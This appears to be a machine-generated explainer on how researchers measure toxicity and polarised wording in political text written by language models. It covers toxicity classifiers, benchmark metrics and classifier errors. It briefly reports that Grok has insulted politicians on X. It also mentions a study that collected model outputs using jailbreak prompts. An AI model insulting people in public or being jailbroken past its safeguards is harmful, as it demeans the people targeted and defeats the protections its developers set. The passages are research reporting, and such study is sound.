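# Toxicity and polarised language in political text generated by large language models

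## What toxic and polarised political text means

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, produce text in response to a written request. People ask them for political text such as posts, replies to strangers, campaign speeches and letters to elected officials. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million publicly released conversations with such systems from 2023 to 2025 and found politics in 3.9 per cent of them. Most of the political messages were requests for information, but 13 per cent were for help with writing.

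Political text generated by a large language model can be insulting, heavily partisan, or both, so researchers need separate measures of insult and partisanship.

Both properties count as possible misuse or social harm, for different reasons. Flooding a forum with partisan posts used to take a lot of time or a lot of helpers. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* that language models make political content easier to produce, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deliberate manipulation with AI-generated content as a harm. Social scientists also use models to simulate voters, and if the simulated conservatives are angrier than real ones, the results will be wrong. A chatbot that replies in public can also insult politicians itself, as Grok has done on the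 social network X.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The pick is usually a weighted lottery, which researchers call random sampling, and a setting called temperature changes the weights. If token *i* starts with probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* its probability becomes

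*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that after the words "The minister's plan is" only two tokens are possible, "flawed" with probability 0.9 and "idiotic" with probability 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves those odds alone. At 0.5 the chance of "idiotic" falls to about 1 per cent, and at 2 it rises to 25 per cent. So the same request can bring a polite answer one minute and an insult the next, and a researcher who wants to know how often a model is rude has to collect many replies.

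The probabilities depend on the model's training. Developers train a base model only to continue text, so if it is given the first half of an angry forum thread, it tends to write more angry posts. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests and avoid harmful output. Any such further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts is called fine-tuning, and outsiders with a copy of the model can do it too. For instance, someone could fine-tune a model on a few thousand posts by one party's supporters to make it write in their style.

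*Ministral 3* (2026), a technical paper on a series of models from the French company Mistral, gives a fairly typical example. The series has nine models, all descended from one larger Mistral model. They come in three sizes, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Mistral released each size in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a "reasoning" version for complex problems. To produce the instruction-tuned versions, Mistral first fine-tuned the base models on curated examples of instruction-following. It then had each model generate two answers to the same request, at a temperature of 0.7, and trained it towards the answer that a separate scoring model rated higher.

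A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and lineage. A claim like "Mistral models are ruder than Gemini models" is therefore incomplete without the names of the models tested from each family.

The prompt is the text that the model receives when someone uses it. It includes the user's request and often standing instructions that the operator of a service has placed before the request. A persona prompt tells the model to write as a particular person or kind of person, such as a retired Republican from Ohio or a young member of the Green Party. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some example texts along with the request. Researchers often give the number of examples, so "5-shot" means five. The choice affects tone because the model can imitate the anger in example posts.

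### Toxic, uncivil, hateful or merely harsh

Much of the current meaning of "toxicity" comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose free scoring service, Perspective API, has been the usual instrument in this research and closes at the end of 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, quote Jigsaw's definition, under which a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably cause others to leave the conversation. They doubt the part about leaving, because hostility towards the other side attracts shares and replies on social media, so the same post may repel one reader and draw in another. In practice, toxicity has come to mean whatever scores highly on a toxicity classifier, a program that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how toxic people are likely to judge it.

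Political scientists use the term incivility, which is broader than toxicity. It covers name-calling and swearing, but also contempt and sarcasm in clean language, which is why *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) describes it as subtler than toxicity. In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini treats incivility as purely a matter of tone and offers a useful test. If removing the vulgar word or the name-calling makes a comment civil without changing its substance, then incivility was all that was wrong with it.

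Some comments fail that test because they contain no rude words. Rossini's example is the opinion that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. She calls this intolerance, meaning speech that attacks a group's rights or standing, whatever its tone. She classes hate speech as one kind of intolerance. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks or demeans people for who they are, such as for their religion, ethnicity or gender. This is a working definition, since international human rights law has no universal one, and it excludes speech about states and public officials. "Trump is an idiot" is therefore uncivil but not hate speech. *Analyzing Uncivil Speech Provocation and Implicit Topics in Online Political News* (2018) compares that sentence with a proposal to bar non-Christians from immigrating, which is hate speech even though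 it is politely worded.

The categories do overlap a great deal. A slur shouted at a minority is toxic, uncivil and hateful all at once. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, had three people label 2,030 memes separately for uncivil tone and intolerant content:

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

The memes come from a collection that researchers built to test hate-speech detection, so these proportions are not a guide to ordinary political talk, though every combination occurs. The table also doesn't show how hard the labelling was. On incivility, the two experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 with each other (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), but each had a kappa below 0.4 with a trained non-expert. Disagreements like these carry over into any program trained on the labels.

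Harsh political criticism is a further complication, because much of it is rude but legitimate. Voorhoof (1997), in *European Court of Human Rights*, recounts the case of Gerhard Oberschlick, an Austrian magazine editor. In 1990 the politician Jörg Haider gave a speech glorifying the generation of soldiers who had fought in the Second World War, whichever side they had been on. Oberschlick printed the speech with a commentary calling Haider a *Trottel*, an idiot. The Austrian courts convicted him of insult. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights held, by seven votes to two, that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The judges reasoned that the word might well offend, but that it was not disproportionate to the indignation Haider had knowingly provoked, and that Oberschlick had given an understandable reason for using it.

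The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) sets out the general principle that the limits of acceptable criticism are wider for a politician than for a private person, and wider still for a government. Rossini (2021), in *More Than Just Shouting?*, studied comments on Facebook and news websites and found that much of the vitriol targeted politicians and included reasons for the opinion. A high toxicity score on a political text is therefore weak evidence that anyone should have suppressed it.

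### Polarisation and polarised wording

Political scientists use "polarisation" to mean two things. Ideological polarisation is the distance between the political positions that people or texts express, especially when those positions cluster at opposite ends of a spectrum. Affective polarisation is dislike and hostility between political camps. Most scholars measure it as the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and how much they dislike the other one, according to *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), and the data usually come from surveys. A single text can be extreme or hostile, but strictly it can't be polarised in either sense, because polarisation requires at least two sides.

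Political text can be hostile without expressing any policy disagreement. In *F\*\*\* You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) analysed 2.4 million replies to political posts on X from the 2024 American election campaign, using a dataset gathered by other researchers. The most common phrase in the highly toxic replies, which gives the paper its title, is extremely hostile but states no position on any issue.

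Zu found that extreme positions and emotionally charged language are only weakly related. A language model placed each opinion that users voiced in conversations on an economic and a social scale from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right), and rated its emotional charge from 0 (calm) to 3 (hostile, or us against them). Distance from the centre correlated with emotional charge at only 0.19 to 0.23, so either one accounts for around 5 per cent of the variation in the other. These messages were written by people, not models. Errors in the automatic ratings would lower the correlation, but hardly from anything close to 1, since a second model's ratings correlated with the first's at 0.71 to 0.75. On Reddit, Wang and colleagues found that positions moved further apart after the release of ChatGPT while hostility fell.

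Polarised wording is a separate property. It means vocabulary, labels and slogans that mark a text as belonging to one side or set one side against the other. In an American argument about pay, "living wage" is a phrase of the left and "job-killing mandate" a phrase of the right. Polarised wording often accompanies an extreme position, but either can occur without the other. A writer can demand "a living wage for working families" and mean a rise of fifty cents, or can propose in neutral language that Congress repeal the minimum wage.

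Wording can also be deeply divisive without containing an insult. *The Enemy from Within* (2025) deals with delegitimisation in Israeli political speech, which is language that denies an opponent's right to take part in politics. An example would be "A party like that has no place in our parliament", which a moderator looking for rude words would not remove.

### Four sentences on the minimum wage

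The invented sentences below all concern a proposal to raise the American minimum wage. The last column gives the score expected from an ordinary toxicity classifier.

| Combination | Sentence | Likely toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and moderate | "Congress should raise the minimum wage in small steps and check after each one whether small firms are cutting jobs." | Low |
| Civil and extreme | "The minimum wage is a socialist mandate, and Congress should abolish it along with every other law on what employers must pay." | Low |
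| Rude and non-partisan | "Whoever drafted this minimum-wage bill is an idiot who can't do basic arithmetic." | High |
| Rude and partisan | "Only a brain-dead Democrat would fall for this job-killing minimum-wage garbage." | High |

The expected scores are guesses, but Maiorova and Hadi P (2025) provide real ones for comparison. They ran comments on political TikTok videos through Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. "A circus of fools", which names no party, scored 0.8, and "TRUMP IS MENTALLY INSANE" scored 0.9. A study that counts every text above 0.5 as toxic would label both toxic, along with the insult to the bill's author and the insult to Democrats. It also wouldn't distinguish the cautious proposal from the call to abolish all wage laws, so the score is close to useless for finding partisan or extreme text.

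The rude partisan sentence opposes a rise in the minimum wage, which is quite an ordinary position. Its contempt for Democrats and the slogan "job-killing" make it polarising, while its toxicity score comes mainly from words such as "brain-dead" and "garbage".

Even as a measure of rudeness, the score depends on wording. Maiorova and Hadi P found that "If she were able to read she could have prepared better" scored 0.0005, although the sneer is obvious. The minimum-wage example would probably also score low if its contempt were phrased as "If Democrats could count, they would have noticed what this bill does to jobs." Removing the abuse from the example leaves "Only a Democrat would fall for this job-killing minimum-wage bill", which is more polite but just as partisan.

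## How software scores text for toxicity

Developers train most toxicity classifiers on comments that people have already judged. Suppose the insult to Democrats from the minimum-wage examples, "Only a brain-dead Democrat would fall for this job-killing minimum-wage garbage", is among the comments that Jigsaw gathers to train Perspective API. Between three and ten crowdworkers read each comment, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), and the share who call it toxic becomes its label. If eight out of ten call the insult toxic, its label is 0.8.

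*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of 1.8 million comments from online forums. Jigsaw asked raters to label each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", and also asked about subtypes such as insults and threats. About 8 per cent of the comments counted as toxic.

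One comment in Hugging Face's *civil comments*, a copy of this dataset, reads "So why is it okay to smear an entire religion over these few idiots?" Its toxicity label is 0.9125, which works out at 73 of 80 raters. By the same calculation, 71 raters saw an insult, 49 saw an attack on someone's identity and 9 saw a threat. Most comments had no more than ten raters. If one rater changes their answer, the label moves by 0.1 when there are ten raters and by a third when there are three.

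Some researchers convert the share of raters who called a comment toxic into a yes or no. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) labelled the comments in this dataset by majority view, so a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did.

### From labels to scores

The classifier is related to the models whose text it scores, but it is smaller and outputs numbers instead of text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with about 102 million parameters, while the smallest Ministral model has 3 billion. Jigsaw first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, using web pages and a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and then trained it on comments labelled by people. The main training set had 38 million records, most of them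 in English. The model reads text byte by byte instead of word by word, so it is less likely to miss altered spellings such as "br4in-dead".

In the labelled stage, the model produces a score *p* for a comment, and the training software compares the score with the label *y*. The penalty for a mismatch is

−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The software adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total penalty over the whole dataset. If the label is 0.8, a score of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a score of 0.99 costs 0.93, while the lowest possible penalty, 0.50, comes at a score of exactly 0.8. The training therefore favours an accurate estimate of the share of raters over a confident guess about the majority.

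The finished classifier can score text that no rater has seen, such as a post that a language model has written. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, describes the toxicity score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic.

It is not entirely clear what a given score means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes the usual view that a score of 0.7 means 7 out of 10 people would find the text toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) also read the score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it by adjusting the scores to fit observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did this on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, which is very unlike real discussions.

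A rough calculation shows that the meaning of a score could depend heavily on how common toxic comments are. In a half-toxic dataset, ten comments with a calibrated score of 0.7 would include seven toxic ones and three harmless ones. If only 8 per cent of comments are toxic, as in Jigsaw's public dataset, harmless comments are 11.5 times as common as toxic ones. There would then be about 35 harmless comments for the same seven toxic ones, so only 17 per cent of the comments with that score would be toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) similarly reports that its participants did not find more toxic comments than benign ones at any level of the Perspective score. It seems safer to use the scores to rank texts than to read them as the percentage of people who would find a text toxic.

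### From scores to verdicts

A researcher who wants to count toxic texts has to choose a threshold. If an insult to Democrats scores 0.8, it counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more of the rude texts but also flags more harmless ones.

Jigsaw's advice on choosing a toxicity threshold, which the moderation-software project ModsysML has reproduced, depends on the purpose. Jigsaw suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for developers who want to remove toxic text from training data, because low thresholds increase the risk of bias. A website with few moderators might hold back only comments that score 0.9 or above, while a large publisher's staff might look most closely at those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the classification is uncertain. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, and much of the later work on language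 models did the same.

A better method is to check the threshold against human judgements. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) tuned the threshold for the rest of its data using the majority votes of annotators who labelled tweets as toxic or nontoxic. Other studies don't use a threshold. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024), for example, compares the median and maximum scores of the replies that left-wing, right-wing and centrist users received.

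Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can drastically change results. To test a classifier, they recommend measures that need no threshold, such as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gehman and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for the Perspective model they used. But an AUC doesn't measure how often a language model produces toxic text, so studies of model-written text usually still use a threshold.

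### The main instruments

Perspective API returns several scores for the same text. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. The service covers 18 languages. The documentation of the *perspective package* for the programming language R defines an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity, and a threat as an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. The insult to Democrats should score high on insult and low on threat. Its identity-attack score is harder to predict because the definition doesn't specify whether a party counts as an identity. Most studies keep only the toxicity score and lose this detail.

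The service does not use the surrounding conversation when it scores a text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also scores only the first 501 characters, which covers most social media posts but only the opening sentences of a campaign speech.

Detoxify is the main free alternative. According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, the content-moderation company Unitary built it because the winners of Jigsaw's public competitions had not released their trained models. Unitary's *toxic bert* page lists three versions and their training data. The "original" version, also called toxic-bert, was trained on the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's first competition. The "unbiased" version was trained on data from the second, which aimed to reduce false alarms on comments that mention identity groups, and the "multilingual" version on data from the third.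 A study that reports "Detoxify scores" without naming the version is therefore incomplete. Researchers can repeat a measurement years later if they download Detoxify and keep a copy, whereas Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without notice and is about to close it.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is an online service that scores text sent by other software. OpenAI's *Moderations* page lists 13 categories of harm, none of which is toxicity, and the service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each. Harassment covers harassing language towards any target, while hate requires a basis such as race, religion or nationality. An insult to Democrats could therefore count as harassment but not as hate. The training data also differ from Jigsaw's. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* mentions real-world data without personal identifiers, expert annotation and synthetic examples.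 There is no reason to expect a harassment score of 0.8 to mean the same as a Perspective toxicity score of 0.8.

Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that classify a text according to a policy in their prompt, so the researcher writes the definition of toxicity. One policy could prohibit contempt for people because of their party, and another could prohibit only attacks on race, religion and other protected characteristics. The insult to Democrats would break the first policy but not the second. This makes guard models easier to adapt to political text than a fixed classifier, but two studies that use the same guard model with different policies may be measuring different things.

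A general language model can also act as a judge, rating text on a scale described in the prompt. Zu used such a judge to rate emotional charge from 0 to 3. A judge can apply definitions that no ready-made classifier covers, such as contempt without rude words, but someone still has to check its ratings against human ones. The wording of the prompt and the temperature can change the rating, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the judge's settings and instructions.

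### From single texts to a figure for a model

Because a model's outputs vary, researchers collect several (*K*) for each of many prompts (*P*) and summarise the scores. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) between them define the four usual summaries.

| Summary | Calculation |
|---|---|
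| Mean score | Add all the scores and divide by *P* × *K* |
| Share above a threshold ("toxic fraction") | Count the outputs above the threshold and divide by *P* × *K* |
| Expected maximum toxicity | Take the highest of the *K* scores for each prompt, add these maxima and divide by *P* |
| Probability of at least one toxic output | Count the prompts with one or more outputs above the threshold and divide by *P* |

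These summaries can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose Model A and Model B each write five replies to one prompt. All of A's replies score 0.25, while four of B's score 0.05 and the fifth scores 0.90.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Share above 0.6 | 0% | 20% |
| Share above 0.2 | 100% | 20% |
| Maximum | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Model A has the higher mean toxicity score, although it may never have written anything a reader would object to. Model B has probably insulted someone in one reply out of five, which is surely the greater worry for a chatbot that answers strangers in public. B looks worse when the models are compared by the share of replies scoring above 0.6, but A looks worse again if the threshold is 0.2.

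The expected maximum also depends on the number of outputs per prompt. If the five texts each answered a different prompt, the highest score for each prompt would be its only score. The expected maximum would then equal the mean, and A would be the more toxic model on both measures.

Some published toxicity figures exceed 1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, a paper on Amazon's testing software, Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues (2024) compared seven models and gave one of them a toxicity of 1.55. They added up the scores for seven categories, such as insult and obscenity, so a single rude sentence could count several times.

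### RealToxicityPrompts

Expected maximum toxicity became a standard measure through RealToxicityPrompts, a test that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, which averaged about 12 tokens, became the prompt. A model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored them.

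GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 50 per cent of harmless prompts, those with toxicity scores below 0.5. The highest score among its continuations of each harmless prompt averaged 0.52. For toxic prompts, the figures rose to 87 per cent and 0.75.

Those percentages are easy to misread, because 25 attempts give a model many chances to fail. If each continuation has an independent probability *q* of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in *K* attempts is

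1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ

If *q* is 3 per cent, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 14 per cent in 5 attempts, 26 per cent in 10 and 53 per cent in 25. A rate of only 2.7 per cent per continuation would produce GPT-3's 50 per cent if every harmless prompt carried the same risk. Because some prompts are riskier than others, the average rate would be higher, but it could still be far below 50 per cent.

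The expected maximum also rises with the number of texts generated. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, write without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Readers therefore need to know the number of texts to interpret a maximum.

Later users of the test changed the procedure. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google model, kept the 25 continuations but used 10,000 of the prompts and allowed up to 100 tokens per continuation. HELM, a Stanford University benchmark of dozens of models, used 1,000 prompts and five continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM also counted identical toxic continuations only once but still divided by five, so a model that repeated the same insult five times would get a toxic fraction of 20 per cent instead of 100. *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, which extended the approach to other languages, used ten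 continuations of up to 512 tokens. Its expected maxima are not comparable with those from 2020, although the measure has the same name.

RealToxicityPrompts gives a model half a sentence from a web page to continue, which suited the base models of its time. People now mostly give instruction-tuned models a request, such as "Write a reply to this senator's post", and the test is a poor substitute for that. Its prompts are also much more toxic than ordinary web text, because Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic sentences to have enough to study. A high score shows that a model can produce abuse when the prompt encourages it, but not how often the model would insult anyone in a political discussion.

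## Errors in toxicity scores for political text

Perspective API gives high toxicity scores to some harmless text, especially text that mentions minorities, and low scores to much hostile text that is politely worded. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers, to measure online discourse in 50 and to filter training data in 29, so its errors carried over into their results. Another 83 papers tested Perspective or tried to outperform it, and 18 critiqued it.

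### Missing context and mismatched labels

Perspective scores a comment without the surrounding conversation, so it can miss an attack. Suppose someone posts "Traitors belong in prison" and a language model replies "Pack a bag, senator." The reply accuses a politician of treason, but it would probably get a low score because its words are harmless in isolation. The opposite error can occur when a writer quotes abuse to condemn it, as in "Calling refugees vermin is disgraceful." Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which classifiers labelled this kind of counterspeech as hateful.

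The 501-character limit mostly hides hostility, since a speech may open with thanks to the organisers and contain no insults until its third paragraph. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's published documentation doesn't mention the limit, so a researcher could easily score thousands of long texts without knowing about it.

The training labels are also broader than the published definition that researchers quote. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions to raters let them call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude remark that would drive nobody away can therefore count as toxic.

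Some political researchers use toxicity scores to measure incivility without explaining why the two should coincide. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022), which scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found a 23 per cent increase in incivility over a decade. The increase may well be real. If a classifier makes the same errors every year, they distort the level more than the trend. The errors could create a false trend if members began to write more about subjects whose vocabulary raises the score, but *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), which used a language model to judge incivility, also reports an increase.

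### How well the scores match human judgements

The most damaging test of Perspective on political text is by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared its scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgements of which tweets were uncivil. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

F1 is a common grade for classifiers. It combines precision, which is the share of flagged texts that really are uncivil, with recall, which is the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags:

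F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. If 100 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil and a classifier flags 100 tweets, only 33 of them correctly, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.33. About two thirds of its flags are wrong, and it misses about two thirds of the uncivil tweets. It would still classify 866 of the 1,000 tweets correctly, because most tweets are civil, so a classifier can be 87 per cent accurate and still detect incivility very poorly. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.18.

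Perspective does better when people judge toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* gave annotators Jigsaw's definition and a random selection of tweets, and Perspective reached an F1 of 0.63. F1 depends partly on how common the flagged texts are, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the gap probably comes from the difference between toxicity and political incivility. Some may also come from the human coders, since even trained people disagree about what is uncivil. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* compared Perspective with manual annotations of American news and also found it inadequate.

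*Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025), a study of 3 million tweets by members of Congress, reports a more favourable result. Motte scored the tweets with Perspective and also had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, judge whether they were toxic by a political definition. Tweets with higher Perspective scores were more often labelled toxic by DeepSeek-V3. This is compatible with an F1 of 0.33, because Motte's chart sorts the tweets into 100 groups by score and shows the average for each group, so errors about individual tweets largely cancel out. The scores may be good enough to follow broad patterns in a large collection but still be bad at identifying which tweets are uncivil.

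The right threshold for politicians' tweets is also unusually low. The average tweet in Motte's data scored 0.05, and 95 per cent scored no more than 0.24. Motte set the threshold at 0.26 because it gave the best F1 against human labels. A threshold of 0.5, which is common in research on language models, would have classed almost all of Congress's tweets as non-toxic.

Other researchers use very different cut-offs. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) scored posts by American legislators with Detoxify and, after checking some by hand, counted only those above 0.82 as uncivil. Only 0.8 per cent of the legislators' tweets met that threshold, while Motte's DeepSeek judge detected toxicity in 7.3 per cent of the tweets it annotated. The samples differ, but the ninefold gap is probably due more to the measurement tools than to how the legislators behaved.

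### Harmless text with high scores

In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. This is probably because "gay" often appears as an insult in online comments, so a classifier trained on them learns to associate the word with abuse.

The problem has persisted since those early versions. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors in *HateBench*, using texts that language models had written about 34 identity groups. To find the most influential words, they replaced the words in 1,000 texts one at a time and recorded how the score changed. For Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open-source detector called TweetHate, the most influential word was "gay".

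Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people as hateful, but 508 of them were harmless, including one that began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." These false alarms did not appear in the original study's results, and Becker and colleagues suspect that their own thresholds caused them. They had chosen the threshold with the best F1 across the whole dataset, and it evidently worked very badly for texts about this group. A courteous political speech about same-sex marriage therefore risks being wrongly flagged as hateful, whichever side it takes.

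Dialect has a similar effect. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers, including Perspective, disproportionately flagged African-American English and slurs that members of a minority use among themselves. Outsiders can measure these disparities but can't trace their cause, because Jigsaw has not documented who its raters were.

Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, according to *Toxic Bias* (2023). Researchers who ask a model for the same campaign post in German and English could conclude that the model is ruder in German, even when the two posts are equally polite. Toxicity scores can also be too low. Hartmann and colleagues mention an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, although the same insult in English scored 0.97.

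### Hostile text with low scores

Detoxify's failure to detect the sneer about a woman's inability to read is typical. Ready-made tools tend to detect blatant incivility such as name-calling and profanity, as Rossini argued in a talk summarised by Snurb (2024) in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers*. They can miss sarcasm and polite contempt, which often contain neither.

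Coded language is harder still to score, because a reader needs background knowledge to recognise it. "Globalist bankers" can be an antisemitic phrase or a complaint about finance, depending on the writer and the audience. Mihaljević and Steffen (2022), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins built a test from kinds of toxic language that detectors had missed. They found serious weaknesses in several categories, even after Jigsaw had announced an improved model.

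This matters more for language models than for angry commenters. An instruction-tuned model usually writes fluent, polite prose, so when it expresses contempt for a party or a minority, it will probably do so in clean language. Becker and colleagues mention another benchmark, SoftHateBench, a set of hostile arguments that stay within platforms' rules. Many systems that catch explicit hate miss these arguments. A low toxicity score for a model's partisan essay is therefore weak evidence that the essay is respectful.

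### Silent retraining

Jigsaw has good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded phrases change. However, it gave users no version numbers, and it announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them there.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts by rescoring, in February 2023, the same sentence halves that Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent, although Pozzobon and colleagues report it as 49 per cent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to harmless, and 232 went the other way. The change was greatest at the top of the scale. The original collection had 25,000 full sentences with scores of at least 0.75, but the new version of Perspective scored only 5,228 that high.

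Models' results changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues report that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts dropped from 0.75 to 0.62, although its output was the same.

Stanford's HELM benchmark had scored each model when it was added and kept that score. In April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and the rank, counted from the least toxic, changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place although its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent, so the models' scores were evidently close together. A Microsoft model slipped two places even though its toxic fraction stayed at 9.6 per cent.

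Because the newer versions scored more leniently, the error tends to make recent models look less toxic than older ones. A researcher who scores a new model and copies an older model's figure from a published paper may find an improvement even if both models write the same text. Rescoring the outputs alone doesn't solve the problem if the researcher still uses the 2020 scores to decide which prompts are toxic. Many prompts in the "toxic" group would no longer qualify if rescored, and milder prompts tend to produce milder continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore everything and publish the date of scoring. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, to detect changes in the scoring tool.

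### One tool as both filter and judge

Some developers score training text with Perspective and discard whatever scores too high, a practice that Google and DeepMind have both reported. Researchers may then use Perspective again to score what the finished model writes.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that this arrangement conceals both kinds of error. If the filter wrongly removes harmless posts in African-American English, the model rarely learns to write that way, so its output contains little that the later test would wrongly penalise. Polite contempt passes the filter, so the model can learn it, and the later test also gives it a low toxicity score.

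The same circularity affects methods for making models less toxic. One such method, DExperts, used texts that Perspective had labelled, and its developers then scored the results with Perspective. A good score may only mean that the model has learned to avoid the words that Perspective penalises. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on a literature review and did not measure the effect, so how much it inflates published results is unknown.

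### Detectors on text written by models

Developers trained most detectors on human comments, so the detectors may not work on text from a language model. Shen and colleagues collected 7,838 texts from six models, partly with jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. Three researchers labelled the texts as hateful or not. For comparison, Shen and colleagues used human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Becker and colleagues later repeated the scoring with their own thresholds.

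| Source of the texts | Perspective's F1, Shen and colleagues | Perspective's F1, Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The figures are best compared within each column, because Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 for hateful texts with the F1 for harmless ones, while Becker and colleagues appear to give it for hateful texts only. Both columns show that text from a model isn't necessarily harder to classify than text from people, and that results for one model may not hold for its successor, even from the same developer.

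Perspective classified 82 per cent of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46 per cent of GPT-4's. Swearing explains much of GPT-4's low figure. It appeared in 53 per cent of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's, often as emphasis in a compliment. A persona prompt that asks a model to write as a foul-mouthed but friendly voter might well cause the same false alarms.

These tests concern hate speech, so an insult to a politician would not count as a positive case, and the models are now old. Becker and colleagues tried to update the test but got no hateful texts from GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS or a newer version of GPT-4. They still conclude that detectors perform worse on GPT-5 than on older models. This conclusion is hard to accept because F1 for hateful texts is meaningless when there are no hateful texts.

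### Language models as judges

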